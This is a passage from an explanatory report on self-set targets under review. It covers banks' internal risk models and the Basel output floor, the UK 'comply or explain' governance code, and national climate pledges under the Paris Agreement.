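The banks' risk estimates for existing customers did not change significantly when those customers' loans moved to the new approach. The banks therefore do not seem to have marked down existing customers' risk, which supervisors would probably have noticed. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The gap in accuracy between the two groups of loans was 1.6 points in 2008 and 1.0 in 2012, so the problem did not grow steadily. This looks more like a single drop in accuracy when a cheaper option appeared than a continuing decline, though five years is a short period.

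More innocent explanations seem unlikely. A bank whose model rates a company as unusually safe is more likely to win its business, so the loans on its books will tend to be the ones it has misjudged. But a bank that sincerely thought a borrower was safe would not normally charge it more. Supervisors may also have made banks keep using approved models that had gone out of date. More discretion should then have helped, yet the mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under the advanced approach, where banks had more discretion. Selection is also an unlikely explanation, because supervisors approved the better models first. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud and make no claim about whether the reform did more harm than good overall.

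Plosser and Santos found similar behaviour among 15 large banks, some of them foreign, that made syndicated loans in the United States. Several lenders share each syndicated loan, and these banks reported their risk estimates to US regulators every quarter between 2010 and 2013, so the researchers could compare each bank's estimate for a loan with the median among the banks sharing it. One bank's default probabilities averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, estimated default probabilities differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%.

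A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and make low estimates without intending to mislead the regulator. However, the pattern remained when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, and it was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. This evidence is weaker than the German evidence in two respects. It compares banks' estimates with one another rather than with actual defaults, so a low estimate could have been correct. Some of the banks were also in a trial period in which their models did not yet determine their capital requirements, though they could expect this to change soon.

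The studies differ on where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was greatest among the safest borrowers, whereas in the American data the link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for risky ones. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the same formula. The German team reasons that a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital, and the American team reasons that a high estimate needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Because the same formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive, and the comparisons of the same borrower across banks deserve more weight.

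### The case for internal models

Standard risk weights also have serious faults. Under the flat weights used before Basel II, a bank could replace a safe corporate loan with a riskier one that paid more interest without raising its capital requirement. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, add that internal models give banks a reason to develop good systems for measuring and controlling risk. They also point out that uniform weights can mislead when banks have very different businesses, so two banks with the same standard ratio may not be equally safe.

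The German evidence partly supports this defence. The approved models underestimated risk overall, but they were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. Banning them would therefore remove a useful way of ranking borrowers along with the bias. The banks that adopted them also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk.

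Supervisors can try to correct the bias by examining models more closely. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the European Central Bank's review of internal models between 2016 and 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings and raised banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models it covered. They argue that large unexplained differences between banks remained afterwards, so supervisors also need a limit on the total.

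### The 72.5% output floor

The Basel Committee agreed on such a limit in 2017. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets are the higher of the amount it calculates with its approved methods, including its own models, and 72.5% of the amount it would calculate under the standard approaches alone. In the Committee's example, a bank's approved methods give 76 and the standard approaches give 140, so the bank must use the floor of 101.5 (72.5% of 140). If its capital requirement is 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 without the floor and 11.2 under the standard approaches.

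The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but unlike a screening menu, it does not make honest estimates the bank's best choice. A bank well above the floor can still reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates. A bank at the floor gains nothing more by lowering them, but it also gains nothing by replacing a risky loan with a safer one that has the same standard weight, which is the same problem flat weights had. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can also use a very low figure for one portfolio without hitting the floor if its other figures are high enough. Floors can be added to other menus too, but in banking at least, the floor supports supervision and could not replace it.

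The Committee's agreements have no force until governments adopt them, and the three main Western jurisdictions have taken different paths. The EU set its floor at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026, and is due to raise it to 72.5% in 2030, but temporary concessions for some loans run until the end of 2032 and could continue until 2036. One concession lets banks apply a weight of 65% to some companies without a credit rating. To qualify, a company must have a probability of default of 0.5% or less according to the bank's own model, so the bank's estimate helps set the standard figure that is supposed to constrain the bank.

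The UK published its final rules in January 2026. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) says they take effect on 1 January 2027, with a further year's delay for models of market risk (the risk of losses from changes in market prices). According to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*, the floor phases in until 1 January 2030.

American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. They would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk and operational risk, so a general output floor would have little effect. For market risk, banks could keep their models, and there would be no output floor. In some cases, a bank whose model gave a higher requirement than the standard calculation could ask its supervisor to let it use the standard figure. Arnal and Lannoo object that this would turn the standard calculation from a floor into a cap. The menu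 would also sort banks less well, because a bank that can compare the two results before choosing will want the lower one.

The American plan quickly led to calls for the EU to depart from the trading rules as well, as Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported. In its own 2026 consultation on bank competitiveness, the European Commission asked whether to raise, lower or otherwise change the 72.5% figure. The European Banking Federation, which represents the industry, wants to extend the temporary concessions and, with less emphasis, to lower the floor. The European Central Bank's supervisors have warned against cutting capital requirements for the sake of competitiveness. Arnal and Lannoo also oppose a lower floor, because the Americans would be removing most of the models that the floor exists to restrain, while European banks would keep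 theirs. But they accept temporary relief for trading, where both sides still allow models and European banks could be at a real disadvantage.

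## Comply or explain: corporate governance codes

The UK Corporate Governance Code recommends one way of running a board, down to how long the chair should stay and who should set the executives' pay. A British listed company that departs from the Code must publicly explain why, and its shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough. In banking, by contrast, the supervisor has to object when a bank's risk model is too optimistic.

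Comply or explain began with a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, which reported in 1992 after a run of British corporate scandals. According to the Institute of Directors in *From principles to prosperity*, the committee wanted companies to follow its code "in the light of their own particular circumstances". Later committees demanded stronger explanations. According to Board Agenda, a governance magazine, Cadbury recommended that companies disclose "reasons" for departing from the code, the Greenbury committee told them in 1995 to "explain and justify" departures, and the Hampel committee expected them in 1998 to point to "special circumstances".

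The recommendations also became stricter, as Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) describe in *Corporate Governance in the UK*. Cadbury's code accepted three-year service contracts for executive directors. The Combined Code, which replaced it in 1998, recommended notice periods of a year or less, since a long contract can mean a large payment to a director who has failed. It also recommended appointing a senior independent director, to whom people could take concerns instead of the chair. A revision in 2004 tightened the definition of independence and recommended that boards review their own performance. The current code, from 2024, applies to financial years beginning since January 2025. Its most demanding addition, Provision 29, took effect a year later. Boards must now review their risk controls at least annually and report on this to shareholders, according to Mondaq's *Corporate law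 update* (2026).

The Code has therefore for the most part become more demanding over three decades. Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the Code, thought its flexibility allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). The argument is plausible, because a rule without exceptions has to suit even the most unusual company it covers, while a company can depart from a recommendation that doesn't suit it.

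### How the duty works

Every company must apply the Code's broad principles, one of which is that the chair should show objective judgement throughout their time in the post. Comply or explain covers only the Code's more specific provisions. Provision 9 recommends that the chair be independent when appointed, and Provision 19 recommends that the chair leave within nine years of first joining the board.

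The code's legal force comes from the UK Listing Rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority, the markets regulator, sets for companies listed in London. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) summarises their requirements. A company must describe how it applied the principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate what it did. It must also disclose any departure from the provisions, give its reasons and state how long the departure lasted. A company that conceals a departure breaks the Listing Rules, but if it discloses the departure and gives a weak reason, it is largely up to shareholders to object.

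Shareholders can question the board, vote against directors or the pay report, or sell their shares. Large investors own shares in so many companies that few can study every annual report, so they buy voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. The first outsider to judge an explanation may therefore be an analyst at a proxy adviser, checking the company against a written voting policy.

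### A chair who stays too long

After nine years on a board, a chair may be too close to the executives to challenge them. Some companies in the 2024 review justified keeping a chair longer by citing the chair's valuable experience or knowledge. The FRC objected that it would expect any board member to have these, so they do not show why the extension is necessary. Explanations for chairs who were not independent when appointed are often just as weak. One company reported only that its non-executive directors had decided that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

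That example appears in the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026). Under the guidance, companies should explain the background to a departure, give a convincing reason for it, describe the risks and what the board is doing about them, and indicate when the departure will end. The explanation should be clear and persuasive to readers. The table applies this advice to an invented pump manufacturer.

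| | Weak explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The chair has served for more than nine years. | The chair joined the board in March 2017, so since March 2026 the company has departed from Provision 19. |
| Reason | The chair has valuable experience. | The company is selling its largest division. The board considered two outside candidates, but either would have taken over in the middle of the negotiations. |
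| Risk | Not mentioned. | The chair may be too close to the chief executive, so the senior independent director now leads the chief executive's annual appraisal. |
| End date | The board keeps the position under review. | A successor will take over at the annual meeting in May 2027. |

The company could reprint the weak version every year. Shareholders can check the better version against events. If the sale closes early, they can ask why the chair is still there, and by June 2027 they will know whether the company kept its word. They still cannot tell whether the board seriously considered the outside candidates, so the decision could be a poor one even if the explanation is good.

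The model explanation in the FRC's guidance comes from Rolls-Royce. In January 2020, after the chair of its pay committee stepped down, the company appointed a successor who had been a member for five months rather than the twelve set by the Code. Rolls-Royce explained that she had attended six of the committee's meetings, had spent four years on the audit committee and had once managed human resources for a workforce of 55,000. The explanation is clear, but this was an easy case, because a resignation had forced the company to depart from the Code and the new chair would complete twelve months on the committee a few months later.

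A company that means to keep its chair indefinitely has a harder task, and the standard for judging its explanation is less clear. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) praises an unnamed company's explanation of why it kept an executive chair. One reason was the chair's "unique experience and strategic value to the business", which is close to the excuse the FRC had rejected a year earlier. This company had also described safeguards, such as clearly defined responsibilities and oversight of the chair. Careful investors could still disagree about whether the explanation was good enough.

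### What companies did with the choice

The most detailed evidence on large British firms comes from Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. They studied 1,286 annual reports from 1998 to 2004, published by 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market. For each report, they recorded whether the company followed eight provisions of the Combined Code and, if not, how it explained the departure. They called an explanation specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's own circumstances, and general otherwise. They did not judge whether a specific explanation made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous.

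Compliance rose every year. In 1998 more than 90% of the companies departed from at least one of the eight provisions, and by 2004 only 44% did. The largest increases came where the new code was stricter than Cadbury's. Compliance with the limit on service contracts rose from 35% to 80%, and the share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%.

The explanations were much less impressive. About 17% of departures had none, in breach of the requirement to give one. For a typical provision, about 90 of every 100 companies complied, two departed without explanation, six departed with a general explanation and two with a specific one. In 1999 Reuters said it had no senior independent director because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". The engineering company BBA gave a better explanation, saying that it had appointed three new non-executive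 directors within a year and wanted the board to settle before it chose one of them.

From 2001 a growing share of explanations were specific, because companies with poor explanations switched to full compliance sooner than others. The researchers followed individual companies and found that most kept the same explanation until they switched, rather than learning to write better ones. The journal version of *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) again reports rising compliance alongside frequent use of standard explanations.

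Explanations were poor elsewhere in Europe too. In 2009, a consortium led by RiskMetrics, a proxy adviser, studied listed companies across the European Union for the European Commission. It judged that companies had not sufficiently explained more than 60% of their departures from their national codes. The Commission's interest alarmed the FRC, which brought senior investors and companies together in December 2011 to agree what a proper explanation was. *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (FRC, 2012) says the FRC hoped this consensus would strengthen its case in Brussels against more prescriptive regulation.

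### The FRC's recent reviews

The FRC now reviews the annual reports of about 100 companies each year. The table shows how many disclosed a departure from at least one provision.

| Year of review | Companies disclosing a departure |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 |
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The drop in 2024 was mainly due to pensions. The 2018 Code recommended that executives receive pension contributions in line with those of the rest of the workforce. Many companies had contracts that promised their executives more, and they moved away from those contracts over several years. By 2025 only three companies in the sample departed from the provision. Companies actually changed how they treated their executives, and this probably would have taken longer if each company had set its own target.

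The number of companies departing from the Code rose again in 2026. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the first review under the 2024 Code, found that the most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and the annual review of the board's performance. The FRC presents the increase as companies making active use of the Code's flexibility, but it could also mean that more boards are keeping chairs for longer than they should. The sample changes every year, and in samples of 100 companies a rise from 25 to 39 is only somewhat larger than one would expect from chance. Small companies, which the FRC assessed separately for the first time, departed slightly more often than the others.

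The counts also omit departures that companies failed to disclose. In 2024 the FRC found a small number of these, far fewer than the year before, and some involved the chair's tenure. A drop in disclosed departures could therefore reflect better conduct or worse disclosure, and telling which requires checking the annual report against the facts.

It is even harder to tell whether explanations are improving. In 2024, the FRC said they were often vague. It announced in a press release a year later that companies were "increasingly" giving clear and specific ones (FRC, 2025), but in its 2026 review it found that their quality was inconsistent and still needed to improve. The FRC published no score for quality in any of these years, so its differing verdicts may reflect different samples or reviewers. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues made much the same complaints two decades earlier.

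### Why companies prefer to declare full compliance

In March 2026 the FRC attributed the problem to a culture in which companies, investors and advisers view departures with suspicion (FRC, 2026). It said companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, using stock phrases that reveal little about how they are run. In accompanying guidance, the FRC added that several companies had reported full compliance despite clearly departing from one or more provisions. It asked shareholders and proxy advisers to leave room in their voting policies for well-explained alternatives.

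Companies have a reason to behave this way if an honest explanation loses them votes. Suppose a board thinks an unusual arrangement would be slightly better for the company, but expects 15% of shareholders to vote against the chair because it is unusual. Many boards would choose the conventional arrangement. A board that could not change an unusual arrangement quickly would be tempted to describe it as vaguely as possible. Companies have told the FRC that they fear such votes, and the FRC acknowledges that some investors and proxy advisers have policies that track compliance with the Code.

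The proxy advisers describe their work differently. *The FRC expects comply or explain disclosures to be "cogent" and "high-quality"* (2024), from ISS, says that the firm, one of the largest proxy advisers, often bases its recommendations on the quality of a company's explanation. *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026), from its rival Glass Lewis, also suggests that proxy advisers do not always punish companies that miss a target. A third of FTSE 250 companies had fallen short of a voluntary target for women on boards, but this led to only 18 recommendations to vote against. Shareholders defeated no pay reports that season, and the number that attracted 20% or more dissent fell from 20 to 10.

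Neither side has published figures comparing votes at companies that complied, companies that explained a departure well and companies that explained one badly, which would settle the matter. Even if the fear is exaggerated, it could still shape behaviour. A director who loses 20% of the vote is still elected, but may be embarrassed enough to avoid a repeat.

### An upward ratchet or a box-ticking exercise?

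There is a good case that comply or explain produced an upward ratchet. The FRC and its predecessors raised the recommendations, and most large companies eventually met them, with the weaker ones catching up even though no law forced them to. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that companies that began to comply usually continued. Shorter contracts and equal pension rates are also changes in conduct, which a company can't make just by rewording its annual report.

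If boards were using the Code's flexibility as intended rather than ticking boxes, some that had been complying would find that a provision no longer suited them, depart from it and explain why. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company in their whole study that stopped complying and gave a specific explanation for anything more than a temporary problem. Most companies that stopped complying with a provision gave no explanation. The researchers concluded that companies make a basic choice between complying and not complying, and do not adjust their governance as circumstances change.

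Another possible explanation for this finding, which Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also considered, is that good reasons to depart are rare. This too weakens the case for flexibility, because if nearly every company should follow a provision, a law with a grace period for sudden resignations would do the same job and would also catch the few companies that neither comply nor explain. They suggested making two provisions on the number and independence of non-executive directors compulsory, since over 95% of companies already followed them and the rest seldom gave good reasons. They saw more value in flexibility for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee, where specific explanations clearly outnumbered missing ones.

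Both readings can be partly right. The Code seems to have worked much like an ordinary rule, raising the standard at companies that were behind. It has not clearly led to experiments in which one company departs from the Code, explains a better method and is copied by others. Compliance figures could not reveal much about such experiments, because they count a company that does far more than the Code recommends the same as one that barely meets it.

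Compliance rose during the same years that Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and the accounting scandals at those two American companies made investors everywhere more interested in governance. British companies might have changed some of their practices even without a code. There is no comparable group of large British companies outside the code to test this.

Even so, companies did not drift towards the least demanding option, whereas the German banks partly did. One reason may be that the Code makes the strict option the default and requires companies to announce publicly when they depart from it, while a bank can adjust its estimates in its own favour without announcing anything. Another may be that the strict option was cheap for companies, since a large company can easily afford a senior independent director and shorter contracts mainly disadvantage the executives. The British record is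 therefore weak evidence about what companies would do if the recommended option were very expensive.

### Does good governance reporting pay?

The evidence conflicts on whether compliance affects company performance. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found no significant difference in share returns between companies that complied and those that did not. The quality of explanations was a better guide to returns. Companies that either complied fully or explained their departures specifically returned 5% a year more than companies that gave general explanations or none. The gap exceeded 12% after the researchers adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value.

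The researchers inferred that shareholders were not reading the explanations. If investors had noticed that vague explanations signalled trouble, they would have sold those shares and bought the others until the gap closed. The size of the gap is also a reason for caution, since simple strategies rarely earn an extra 12% a year. The researchers had not adjusted for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing so, and they expected the two groups to differ in momentum.

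Another study, *The UK Code of Corporate Governance*, counted departures by FTSE 350 companies from 2000 to 2003 and found that companies with fewer departures did earn higher returns. It notes that earlier research had found a weak link or none. Both studies cover a few years around a stock market crash. In both, companies chose whether to comply, and well-run companies may be more likely both to follow codes and to make money. The rise in compliance is therefore much better established than any benefit to shareholders.

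### What the design needs from its audience

Comply or explain works only if readers can understand the explanations and tell a reason from a stock phrase. Shareholders in large companies have the expertise or can buy it, but they may not think checking the explanations is worth the time. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues saw little sign that anyone pressed companies for better ones.

The audience also needs the power to act and must be willing to use it before something goes wrong. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied companies with a long record of departures, which they called "serial non-compliers", and considered how far a strong share price justified the departures. The supermarket chain Morrison fits that description. It departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues examined and had neither non-executive directors nor an audit committee. It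 said that its directors were "mindful" of the Code. Shareholders had the power to act all along, but apparently did not object while the company did well. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, soon followed by three more. Over the next year its shares fell almost 40% behind the index of the largest companies. Shareholders used their power only after they had lost money, and Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and had five by September.

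Finally, the audience needs a stake in the harm. Suppose a company saves £1 million a year by not having an independent check on its safety spending, and that this adds a 1% annual chance of an accident. The accident would cost shareholders £50 million and the neighbours £500 million. The expected cost to shareholders is £0.5 million a year, so they gain from the departure even if they understand the risk perfectly. The expected cost to both groups together is £5.5 million a year. A truthful explanation would satisfy the shareholders, though it should alarm the neighbours, who have no vote. The gap between the two groups' losses would be widest where an accident could be catastrophic.

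## National climate pledges: self-set targets under review

Governments that join the 2015 Paris Agreement set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and review one another's progress. Every country suffers if the targets are too weak, so these governments have a stake in the result that the shareholders of a dangerous company may lack. But each government also has its own targets to defend and would prefer the others to do most of the cutting.

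The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement's negotiators persuaded almost every government to join by letting each country write its own target. The agreement's shared aim is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

### How the cycle works

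Every five years each party submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each new pledge should go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but nobody can impose a target or reject a weak pledge. Two years before the pledges are due, governments hold a global stocktake to assess their collective progress and call for further action. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, so the pledges due in 2025, most of which run to 2035, were the first to follow one. Governments also report on their progress every two years. Experts examine the reports, and other governments can question each party in sessions meant to be helpful rather than punitive.

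It can be hard to tell whether a new pledge goes further than the old one when both are measured against forecasts. Suppose a country expects to emit 150 units in 2035 and pledges to stay 20% below that, which allows 120. If it later raises the forecast to 170 and the pledge to 25%, the pledge sounds stronger but allows 127.5. The International Energy Agency found that most emerging and developing economies still measure their pledges against a forecast of faster growth. Nigeria has moved to a clearer form and now pledges to emit 32.2% less in 2035 than it did in 2018.

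### What the law requires

The agreement is a binding treaty that requires each party to submit a pledge every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its emissions. The targets in the pledges are not binding, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish parties.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice interpreted these duties more strictly than many governments had. In an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the judges unanimously held that parties have limited freedom to choose their pledges. Each party must exercise due diligence, and the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each party must then take measures that could reasonably achieve its pledge. The Court added that states outside the agreement also have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and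 that a state in breach could owe compensation.

Advisory opinions do not bind governments, though lawyers can cite them in national courts. The Court's test is also difficult to apply to any one country, because a shortfall in the total does not show who should have promised more. In *The new NDCs for 2035*, a study from the Dutch environmental agency PBL, Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026) compared the pledges of 14 members of the G20 group of large economies with several ways of dividing the cuts needed to limit warming. Some methods look for the cheapest cuts worldwide, while others consider countries' wealth, population or past emissions. Every pledge except Russia's was consistent with at least one method of keeping warming below 2°C, yet the pledges of all countries together were not enough. A method that requires little from one country usually requires more from others,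 so almost every government can find one that makes its own pledge look fair.

### Late pledges and the American withdrawal

Governments had agreed to submit new pledges 9 to 12 months before the November 2025 climate summit, which meant by February 2025. Only 64 parties had done so by the end of September, according to the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) from the UNFCCC, the UN body that administers the climate talks. The total reached 113 on 9 November, just before the summit. On 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, it was 167, according to a draft text from the next summit, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

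The deadline gives UN staff time to add up the pledges before governments meet to discuss them. The 64 early pledges covered only about 30% of global emissions, which the UNFCCC cautioned was too little to support general conclusions about the world. A government that waits can also see what others have promised before it commits itself.

The United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left the agreement in January 2026, abandoning the pledges it had made in 2021 and 2024. A rule that each pledge must go further than the last cannot bind a country that can leave with a year's notice. The University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) estimate that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group of independent analysts, puts the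 effect at 0.06 to 0.07°C.

### Have the pledges become more ambitious?

The IEA's figures compare three rounds of pledges by the average yearly change each implied in carbon dioxide from energy, the largest source of emissions. Some parts of the pledges are conditional, usually on foreign finance or action by other countries.

| | Average yearly change in energy emissions |
|---|---|
| Actual trend since 2010 | +1.1% |
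| First pledges for 2030, submitted in 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised pledges for 2030, made around the 2021 Glasgow summit | about −1% |
| New pledges for 2035, unconditional parts only | +0.4% |
| New pledges for 2035, including conditional parts | −0.3% |

Ambition rose between the first and second rounds of pledges and then fell back. Part of the fall may be because the IEA no longer counts the American pledge. The average also hides a wide split. The new pledges of advanced economies imply cuts of 5.5% a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6% a year, barely different from the 2.7% implied by their previous pledges.

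The 64 parties that submitted new pledges by September 2025 went further than in their earlier ones. Their projected emissions in 2035 are 6% below the level they had promised for 2030 and 17% below their 2019 level. The share with targets covering the whole economy also rose, from 81% to 89%. But the implied pace of cuts hardly changes, from about 1.1% a year between 2019 and 2030 to 1.2% a year between 2030 and 2035. A government can meet the rule on progression by extending its existing trend for another five years.

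Meanwhile, the required cuts are getting steeper. Hooijschuur and colleagues calculated that if countries meet their pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be about 2.5 billion tonnes lower than the pledges imply for 2030. A typical path to 1.5°C requires a fall of roughly 8.5 billion tonnes over the same five years, so the gap between the pledges and that path widens by 6 billion tonnes, to 28 or 29 billion. The stocktake had also asked countries to revisit their 2030 targets, but only about 15 parties, which together account for 1% of global emissions, updated theirs.

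UNEP's annual estimates of warming by the end of the century tell a similar story.

| UNEP report | If countries meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The improvement in 2025 was smaller than it looked. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of it, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports a 2026 figure for pledges that is back within the 2024 range. Climate Action Tracker also projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from the year before, and concludes that climate action has essentially stalled for five years.

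Emissions are growing more slowly than they used to, even though the newest commitments are not noticeably bolder. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have risen by 0.8% a year since 2016. They were roughly flat in 2025, at 58.4 billion tonnes, though fossil fuel emissions continued to rise and the figures are provisional.

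### Why the totals differ

Within about a year, analysts published estimates of the pledges' effect in 2035 that ranged from a cut of 17% to an increase.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compared with | Change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, October 2025 | 64 parties | 2019 | −17% |
| UNFCCC, November 2025 | World, with 113 new pledges | 2019 | −12% |
| Hooijschuur and colleagues, June 2026 | World, with 104 new pledges | 2019 | −8 to −9% |
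| UNEP, October 2026 | World, with pledges from about two thirds of countries | 2025 | −11 to −15% |
| UNFCCC, October 2026 | World, with 154 new pledges | 2019 | −6% |
| IEA, 2026 | Energy-related carbon dioxide only | 2024 | about +4% |

Some of these differences come only from how the figures were calculated. The Dutch researchers counted the European Union as one party, which is why they found 104 new pledges at the end of March 2026 when the IEA counted more than 130 countries with them. UNEP's cut looks larger than theirs mainly because it is measured from 2025, when emissions were higher. Measured from the Dutch figure for 2019, UNEP's cut would be about 7 to 11%.

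The November update of the UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) gives a global emissions cut of 12% with land use, such as forests and farmland, included and 7% without it. The UNFCCC's 2026 estimate is a 6% cut, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets, as Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reported.

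The UNFCCC's estimate fell from 12% to 6% in a year partly because the earlier one included the Biden administration's pledge. For that earlier estimate, UN staff also had to guess what countries that had not submitted pledges would promise. The number of new pledges has since risen from 113 to 154, but the share of global emissions they cover has risen only from 69% to 71%, presumably because the United States has dropped out.

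The most important choice in adding up the pledges is how to count a country that is likely to emit less than its pledge allows. Hooijschuur and colleagues expect China, India and Russia to do so under their current policies, though such projections are uncertain, and they used the lower projected emissions for these countries instead of the pledges. Taking every pledge at face value would have raised the 2035 total by 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes, putting it slightly above the world's 2019 emissions and above what they expect from current policies alone. So most of the cut in their headline figure comes from policies that some countries already have, and the pledges do not require it.

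The estimated emissions gap also depends on the path used to measure it. In 2026 UNEP stopped using a path that keeps warming very close to 1.5°C, because such a path was no longer possible. On its new path, emissions start falling in 2025, and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Assuming countries meet their conditional pledges, the 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes on the new measure and would have been 25 billion on the old one, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary. Anyone comparing headline gaps from different years could mistake the switch to a less demanding path for progress in cutting emissions.

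Governments could make pledges easier to compare by agreeing on what each must contain. They discussed this at the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, but reached no consensus and postponed the matter to the next session, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network.

### Did the stocktake shape the new pledges?

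Of the 64 parties in the UNFCCC's 2025 report, 88% said the global stocktake had informed their pledges, and 80% gave details. But the parties had agreed in Dubai to explain how they had used it, so a mention may show only that a government met this reporting commitment.

In *GST in NDCs*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific evidence by checking 75 pledges, covering about 81% of global emissions, against 14 paragraphs on emission cuts in the stocktake decision. They used an AI tool to find relevant passages and checked its results by hand. For each paragraph, they recorded whether a pledge dealt with the topic and whether it explicitly credited the stocktake.

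Of the pledges, 92% mentioned the stocktake, but only 71% drew on any of its specific paragraphs. The call to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of efficiency improvement was cited most often, in 60% of pledges. The shift away from fossil fuels was cited in 43%, often in vague wording, and the phase-down of coal in 27%. Only 19% cited the call to end inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, and only 9% cited the request to revisit 2030 targets.

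Countries often addressed a topic without crediting the stocktake. For example, 88% of the pledges addressed economy-wide targets, but only 41% linked them to the Dubai decision. Beuermann and colleagues suggest that many countries were already moving in that direction. Some governments may also have responded to pressure from the stocktake without acknowledging it. Counting references cannot show how much the stocktake changed, because that depends on what each country would have pledged without it. The study does show that governments more readily adopted a numerical goal for something they wanted to build than requests to give something up.

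The same division appeared in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the summit ended without its planned political agreement. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. A reader more sympathetic to the EU could blame the countries that refused to repeat what they had all accepted in Dubai three years earlier.

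### What an experiment and a model predict

The effect of review is hard to isolate in the real world because nearly every country joined the agreement at about the same time. Barrett and Dannenberg avoided this problem by using a poker-chip game to compare groups with and without review in the form of grades. Grading raised promises more reliably than it raised contributions.

Climate policy shows the same gaps between goals, pledges and conduct as the game did. The Paris goal is stricter than the national pledges, and the pledges, taken together, are somewhat stricter than current policies. But the experiment's review was harsher than the agreement's. The students graded each player, whereas the stocktake assesses only the collective effort and the sessions on individual countries avoid verdicts. However, governments deal with one another for decades and also face voters, courts and campaigners,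 who may respond to a weak pledge more strongly than a fellow student would. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that promises can rise without conduct improving than it is of how large this effect is under the Paris Agreement.

The economist Bård Harstad (2023) modeled the pledging stage in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. Each country proposes its own contribution, and then all must accept the whole set or face a delay before trying again. No country knows exactly how small a pledge the others will accept. A bigger pledge makes rejection less likely, so a selfish country gives some weight to the others' interests, though less than to its own. Pledges in the model are lower than if the countries had negotiated all the cuts jointly, but more countries join because membership is less demanding.

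A simplified example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose there are five countries. Each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, and making x units of cuts costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If m countries join an agreement and each gives weight w to every other member's benefit, each member cuts 1 + w(m − 1) units.

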